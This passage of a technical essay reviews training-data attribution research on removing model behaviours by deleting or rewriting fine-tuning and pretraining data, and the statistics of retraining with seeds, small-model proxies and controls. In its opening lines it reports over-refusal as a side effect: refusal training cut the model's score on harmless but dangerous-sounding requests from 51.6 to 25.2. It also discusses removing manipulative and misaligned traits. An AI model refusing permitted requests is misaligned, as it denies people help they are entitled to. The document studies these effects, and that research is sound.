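Deleting examples from opposite ends of the influence ranking gave identical scores, although the ranking implied opposite effects. Rewriting examples to refuse worked best on the selected examples, but rewriting them to comply did nearly as much damage on random ones, so selection does not explain all of the effect. Teaching the model to refuse on the examples in the first column also reduced its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 51.6 to 25.2.

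Rewriting training examples changes the balance of evidence faster than deleting them, as with Li and Sreedhar's pronoun edits. In one example that scored as weakening abstention, the prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer confidently compared them. Rewriting that answer to admit ignorance removes an example of overconfidence and adds one of abstention.

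Rewriting seems to help most when a prompt calls for the desired behaviour and the existing answer doesn't show it. Luo and colleagues also selected examples for which the model's internal activity most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting the answers to abstain did little, probably because many of them already abstained. They state that an influence score does not predict the effect of a rewrite, because it concerns the original answer, and they use it only to decide which examples to change.

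Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with deletion on a broad dataset. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 general examples and tried to remove seven behaviours that appeared after training, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples according to several attribution methods. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than deleting random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10% of the dataset did not make the model say it less.

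They also trained the model only on programming problems. All the behaviours except refusal increased, though some increased less than with the full data. Their best guess is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours in an earlier stage of training, as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning could bring them out. Deletion worked somewhat better when they started from a version without that earlier stage, which supports the guess.

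These experiments used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so full-scale training might give different results. One result also conflicts with the idea that changing examples works where deleting them fails. Stripping the bold marks from all the training documents did not reduce the share of answers with bold text, which is surprising enough that the experiment needs to be repeated.

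### What the successes have in common

The successful removals have three features in common:

- The fine-tuning set was small compared with a pretraining corpus. Some had only thousands of examples, and even OLMo 2's 378,341 pairs were few enough to rank in a day and train on again.
- The behaviour was narrow, and the model had acquired it in the stage that the researchers repeated. OLMo 2 almost never complied with harmful requests before preference training, so deleting the responsible pairs only had to prevent a recent change.
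- The researchers measured the result on a retrained model.

The removals that DATE-LM tested fit this pattern too. But small size and retraining do not guarantee success, because the failed removals had both. Rosser and Lee's general dataset was smaller than OLMo 2's preference data, and they retrained in every experiment. The best explanation for the different outcomes is whether the behaviour came from the deleted data. Fine-tuning on the full data increased refusal, but fine-tuning on programming problems alone did not, and refusal was the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter out.

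Retraining only the last stage also limits the side effects. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted 30,000 pairs, the model kept everything it had learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. Its skills in mathematics and conversation came mostly from those stages, so it is unsurprising that they survived. Their survival is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer deleted pretraining text.

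### Proposing a removal and justifying it

Did the attribution scores justify these removals, or did they only propose candidates that retraining then justified?

The scores were arguably part of the justification. Several experiments used random deletion as a control, and the deletions selected using the scores did much better. Nobody could have found the right 30,000 pairs by trying subsets at random. A good record can also justify relying on a method without retesting it every time, much as a doctor prescribes a drug without running a new trial for each patient. If scores had correctly predicted the results of many similar removals, a developer could reasonably act on the next prediction.

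The results so far do not support that much trust. Four of the studies used EK-FAC to rank data. Deleting examples by these rankings substantially reduced misaligned traits in Kowal et al. and shifted misalignment in the expected direction in Paulo et al., but it had no reliable effect in Luo et al. and barely beat random deletion in Rosser and Lee's financial-advice test. The researchers could not tell from the scores beforehand which result to expect. None of them used the scores to predict how many percentage points a behaviour would change, so there are no such predictions to assess yet.

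Xiao and Aranguri used attribution scores to choose which data to remove, but their evidence that the removal worked came from retraining, at least for the capabilities they tested. The retrained model gave fewer harmful answers and was as good at mathematics as before, which they would have known even if they had lost the scores after retraining. Without retraining, they would not have known that deleting 30,000 pairs worked better than deleting 12,000 with one ranking and worse with another.

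Reading the data can also give a reason to correct or delete it. Someone who finds a pair that rewards a model for complying with a dangerous request can correct it as a labelling error, whatever its score. Xiao and Aranguri found such pairs with the help of the scores, but the reason for deleting them was visible in the text. The developer with the manipulative model has a harder decision, because a scam report with a high attribution score isn't a mistake, and reading it gives a reason to keep it.

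### From fine-tuning data to a pretraining corpus

Some of these deletions were at least as large as the developer's supporting region of 10,000 documents, and ranking a corpus of 10 million documents is feasible. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues report, their fast method would take about a week on the same hardware and Concept Influence about four and a half months, though splitting the work across several machines would shorten this. Xiao and Aranguri's method would need changes because it subtracts a rejected answer, which an ordinary document doesn't have.

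The greater difficulty is that a model has only random weights before pretraining, so there is no useful earlier version to return to. OLMo 2 already had its general skills and almost none of the fault before preference training, which showed that a model could have the skills without the fault. The developer does not know whether any model trained on the remaining 9.99 million documents would be tactful and able to spot fraud but have no tendency to manipulate.

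Deleting text from the whole pretraining corpus could prevent a model from learning a behaviour, whereas filtering only the fine-tuning data may fail because the model has already learned it. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still had less knowledge of biological threats after further training on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. However, that filter used a classifier to remove a body of specialised knowledge, and no attribution study covered here has tested an equally thorough removal of a social behaviour.

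The developer should first run a simpler check by measuring how often the model writes manipulative messages after pretraining and after each later stage. If the behaviour appears only after preference training, the OLMo 2 result is a good precedent, and the developer should look in the preference data. If it appears right after pretraining, these successes are weak evidence about what deleting the 10,000 documents would do.

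## Retraining as the test: randomness, model size and controls

To find out what deleting the 10,000 documents does, the developer has to train at least two models, one on the full corpus and one without the documents, and compare them. But the two models would differ even if the developer deleted nothing, because each training run uses its own random seed.

### Removal as a shift in a distribution

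In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from all the models that the same data could produce. Deleting data changes the distribution, and retraining gives one draw from the new one. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of some measurement, such as a fraud-spotting score, over training runs on corpus $D$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is

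$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\ P_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the change in the mean, the increase in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to turn into the other.

The choice affects which examples count as influential. In a small regression task, deleting one data point changed the average prediction more than deleting any other. Deleting its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Deleting scam reports could likewise leave the average fraud-spotting score almost unchanged but make it a matter of luck whether the one model the developer releases is any good at spotting fraud.

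This view also helps explain why Bae and colleagues found almost no correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch, since it takes many runs to detect the effect of deleting a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that such tests are noisy, and that the near-zero correlations don't show that influence functions fail.

They also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. They calculate how each training step would have changed if the example had slightly less weight, and prove that under certain conditions the result approaches the influence estimate, except for changes in directions where the loss is flat. On a dataset of concrete strength, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The derivation is a good answer to the objection that a neural network has many minima,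 but it requires training to converge and still treats deletion as a small change in weight, so it does not support premises 2 and 3.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose fraud-spotting scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If deleting the documents has no effect, one run with them and one without will still differ by more than one point 38% of the time. If deleting them lowers the score by one point on average, the model trained without them will still score higher 19% of the time.

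The developer therefore needs several runs in each arm, meaning each group of runs trained on the same data. The usual formula for the number per arm is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true effect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With $\sigma=0.8$ and $\delta=1$, the formula gives ten runs per arm, or eleven or twelve if the developer has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. Detecting a half-point effect takes four times as many runs.

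A standard deviation of 0.8 is realistic. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion weights each, changing only the initial weights. The table gives the variation they found on five tests. The last column shows the formula's result for a one-point effect.

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
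| HellaSwag (finishing descriptions of everyday events) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 0.55 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 19 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 2.15 | 72 |

A developer who writes a new test with 100 scams should expect it to be about as noisy as COPA. Writing more questions is much cheaper than training more models. Madaan and colleagues also recommend measuring the probability a model assigns to an answer. This probability varies much less between runs, relative to its average, than the share of correct answers does.

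The formula also applies to the safety results from DATE-LM, where the share of unsafe answers seemed to vary by about ten points between runs. If the standard deviation was seven points, which is a guess, it would take about three runs per arm to confirm the best result, a fall of 18 points, and about 35 runs per arm to confirm the fall of 4.7 points.

The standard deviation is hard to estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculated how many seeds researchers need to compare speech models' treatment of different groups. Its estimates ranged from one to 94, depending on the measure, but came from only six runs and are accurate only to an order of magnitude. If the developer's 0.8 came from six runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0, and the number of runs needed anywhere from four to 60.

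Giving both arms the same initial weights or the same data order removes little of the noise, and deleting data changes the order anyway. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a model's loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

Average scores also don't show how much individual answers vary. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten models at each of five sizes, up to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement between two models' individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So if the retrained model stops inventing a deadline in reply to one prompt, the seed could be the reason. Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers whose loss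 had spiked during training. If a fifth of runs went wrong in this way, a comparison of two runs would include at least one bad run 36% of the time.

### Skills that some runs never learn

The formula assumes that scores cluster around an average, which is not true of every skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that at a given size some models learn a skill and others don't, depending on the seed. Larger models are more likely to learn it, so a skill that seems to appear suddenly at some size may have been growing more likely as size increased. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that such skills can also appear abruptly during training, when the model learns which earlier words to attend to.

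Deleting data could change the probability of learning a skill. Suppose 80% of runs on the full corpus learn to spot polite scams, but only 50% do so without the supporting region. If the developer compares one run of each kind, half the time both models have the skill or both lack it, and the deletion appears harmless. One time in ten, only the model trained without the region has the skill, and the deletion appears to help. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 36 runs with the region and 36 without. Because the deletion may change how many runs learn the skill, the developer should look at the individual scores in each group before averaging them.

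### Fixing a margin in advance

Researchers often report that removing data caused "no significant difference" in other capabilities. This can mean that the removal did no harm or that there were too few runs to detect it. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a true loss of one point produces a significant result only about one time in five.

The second condition for a safe removal is that the loss stays within a margin the developer stated beforehand. To test this, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss and checks that the whole interval lies below the margin. The table shows two invented experiments, each with a margin of two points and a measured average loss of 0.6.

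| | 3 runs per arm | 20 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the loss | −1.2 to 2.4 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Loss shown to be under two points? | No | Yes |

The smaller experiment finds no significant difference but can't rule out an unacceptable loss, while the larger one finds a real loss and shows that it is acceptable. A developer who judged removals by significance would prefer the weaker evidence, and could make almost any removal look harmless by running fewer experiments.

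The same formula gives the number of runs needed, if $\delta$ is now the gap between the margin and the true loss. If the deletion does no harm, about ten runs per arm give an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under one point. If the developer requires 20 capabilities to pass this test and their scores vary independently, about 23 runs per arm are needed for an 80% chance that all of them pass.

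### What small models can predict

Few developers can afford to train 20 full-sized models for such a test. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), it is uncommon to repeat runs with independent seeds even when comparing pretraining methods on models with a few billion weights. The affordable alternative is to test the deletion on small models.

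Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, measured how well this works. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten corpora, including books, scientific articles and Wikipedia pages. They checked whether the corpora that led to a high loss on a test for small models also did so for models with 760 million weights. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the large models' losses explained by a linear fit on the small models' losses.

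| Test | 57 million weights (175 times less compute) | About 40 million weights (370 times less) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

These results are impressive for such small models, but their predictions were worst on SQuAD. This is worrying because SQuAD is the test most like an attribution target, since four of the ten corpora came from methods that choose documents to help or hurt performance on it. One test isn't enough to establish that this similarity is the reason for the poor predictions.

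The ten corpora also differed from each other far more than the developer's two do. If the large models' losses ranged over two units and the predictions were typically off by 0.1, $R^2$ would still be about 0.97. But the small models would be useless for predicting an effect of 0.02, and deleting 0.1% of a corpus may well have an effect that small.

An experiment with images comes closer to a targeted removal. For each of four test photographs, Khaddaj and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the training photographs, choosing the most influential, the most similar or a random set, among other options. In some cases they deleted up to 75% of the photographs in the same class. They trained eight small networks, and eight with about 64 times as many weights, on each remaining set. The small networks' average results predicted those of the large networks with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. This is encouraging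 evidence that targeted deletions can have similar effects on models of different sizes, though four test photographs are too few to show how often they do.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, are less optimistic. They compared 23 versions of training data, including six that each left out one part of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. They adjusted the large models' training settings to suit each version, as a developer would in practice. Small models trained with ordinary settings ranked the versions only roughly as the large ones did (correlation below 0.75). A slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse which of two versions looked better. A removal could therefore appear harmful just because the old settings no longer suit the remaining data.

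Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which raised the correlation above 0.92. They explain that very small steps leave mainly first-order effects, while larger steps also bring in the curvature of the loss. The remedy is therefore good for ranking versions of a corpus. But it may be unreliable for measuring the size of a side effect, because curvature is partly why deleting a whole region has a different effect from the sum of the effects of deleting its examples one at a time.

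### Capabilities that the small model lacks

A developer can't measure the loss of a skill that a small model never had, as with Rathi and Radford's smaller models. On a test of detecting scam messages, such a model would score about 50% before and after the deletion, even if a full-sized model would fall from 95% to 60%. Van der Wal and colleagues found that all their models, which had up to 410 million weights, did no better than guessing on four of their eight tests of general ability.

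Khaddaj and colleagues found a partial workaround for this. On two tests, small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still predicted the large models' losses well. The probability of the right answer can change before the model gets any more answers right. However, that probability could drop simply because the model was trained on fewer messages written like the ones in the test, so a drop doesn't show whether a larger model would lose the ability to judge them.

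Small models are also trained on less text. If the amount of text is scaled in the usual proportion to model size, a model with 57 million weights is trained on about a thirteenth as much as one with 760 million. If the larger model's corpus contained the developer's 10,000 documents, the smaller model's would contain about 770. Including all 10,000 would make them 13 times as large a share of the smaller model's training data. The developer can't keep both the number and the share the same, and nobody knows which matters for a social skill.

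The best precaution is to test the deletion at three or more model sizes, starting with the smallest at which a model trained on the full corpus clearly has each skill, and see whether the losses grow or shrink with size. The benefit and harm of the deletion may change differently as models get larger. In the experiments covered so far, filtering medical text was more effective in larger models, and those models were less likely to lose a rare pronoun rule.

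### Controls

Even with enough runs at the right model size, comparing two arms only shows that the models differ. The developer needs more arms to find out why, and each tests a different part of the inference from attribution.

| Control | What it tests | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the full corpus with new seeds | How much results vary when nothing changes | 6 |
| Remove a random set of equal size | Whether the scores found documents that matter | 1 |
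| Remove the region in several doses | Whether the effect grows in a straight line | 2 |
| Remove each half of the region, then both | Whether the effects add up | 3 |
| Remove a related, unscored region | Whether other text teaches the same things | 4 and 5 |
| Replace the removed text, or shorten training | Whether a side effect comes from having less text | 5 |

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the control of retraining with new seeds to measuring the same object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. The project had earlier reported differences between training methods that were smaller than the differences between seeds.

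The random set used as a control should contain as much text as the region, not just as many documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) is a good example of this comparison. It compared a way of selecting training data with random selection and another method, retraining each with three seeds while keeping the chosen data fixed, for 36 runs in total. The developer should also draw more than one random set, in case one happens to contain something important. Even then, random sets are a weak baseline for a region as small as 0.1% of the corpus.

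A more demanding control is to delete a related region, made up of honest advertisements, complaint letters and customer-service emails with low attribution scores. If this damages tact as much as deleting the supporting region does, the damage probably comes from losing correspondence in general, and adding other letters might repair it. Deleting both regions together then tests whether they can substitute for each other, as in the toy case where either region is enough. Measuring this interaction takes about twice as many runs per arm as measuring a single effect of the same size.

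The developer could delete the region in several doses, using the same stages as the proposed benchmark and choosing the documents for each dose at random from within the region. Deleting the highest-scoring documents first would make it hard to separate the effect of the amount deleted from the effect of the ranking. Testing several doses may also show that a smaller removal is better, for example if deleting 50% removes most of the manipulation and the damage to fraud-spotting starts only at 90%.

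The developer also has to decide whether and how to replace the deleted text. If a region makes up 5% of the training text, shortening training by 5% could weaken every skill slightly, which would look like a side effect of losing those particular documents. Repeating the remaining text, as Tice and colleagues did, keeps the length the same but gives everything else more weight. Adding new text could improve the model for reasons unrelated to the deletion. The developer should use the method planned for the final training run and apply it to the random set too, so that the two retrained models differ only in which documents are missing from their training data. The choice should hardly matter if the region is 0.1% of the corpus.

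### Cost, and what one small run can show

Nine arms would cover all these controls: the full corpus, the whole region, its two halves, doses of 25% and 90%, a random set, the related region, and both regions together. Ten runs of each would make 90. At the smaller gap in scale that Khaddaj and colleagues studied, 175 small runs cost as much as one large one, so the experiment would cost about half as much as training the large model once. For a developer of very large models, this is a lot of money, but not an absurd amount to spend before changing the corpus. The developer could start with the full corpus, the region and a random set, and add the other arms only if the first results look promising.

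*ReScraper* (2026) shows that a modest version is practical. It compared two ways of cleaning web pages by training five models with 400 million weights on each version of the data. The worst model trained on one version scored higher than the best trained on the other, so the difference was clear without many more runs. But because of the cost, it measured the variation between seeds only at its smallest model size. Developers who can afford only one or two large runs would have to assume that the variation at full size is similar to the variation they measured in smaller models.

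A developer who has trained only one small model without the region can still detect large effects. With a standard deviation of 0.8, two single runs have to differ by 2.2 points before seed noise is an unlikely explanation. If manipulative messages fall from 30% of replies to 2%, the deletion probably worked at that model size. If fraud-spotting falls by 20 points, the developer should pause and repeat the run with another seed, because either the deletion is harmful or that model failed to learn the skill by chance. An unchanged fraud-spotting score is much weaker evidence that the deletion is harmless, because a single pair of runs could miss a loss of two points, and the loss could be much larger in a bigger model.

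Such a run therefore supports only the conclusion that, in one small model, deleting the region greatly reduced manipulative messages, with no large loss observed on the tests used. That would justify more runs, but not removing the documents from the corpus of the model the developer plans to release.
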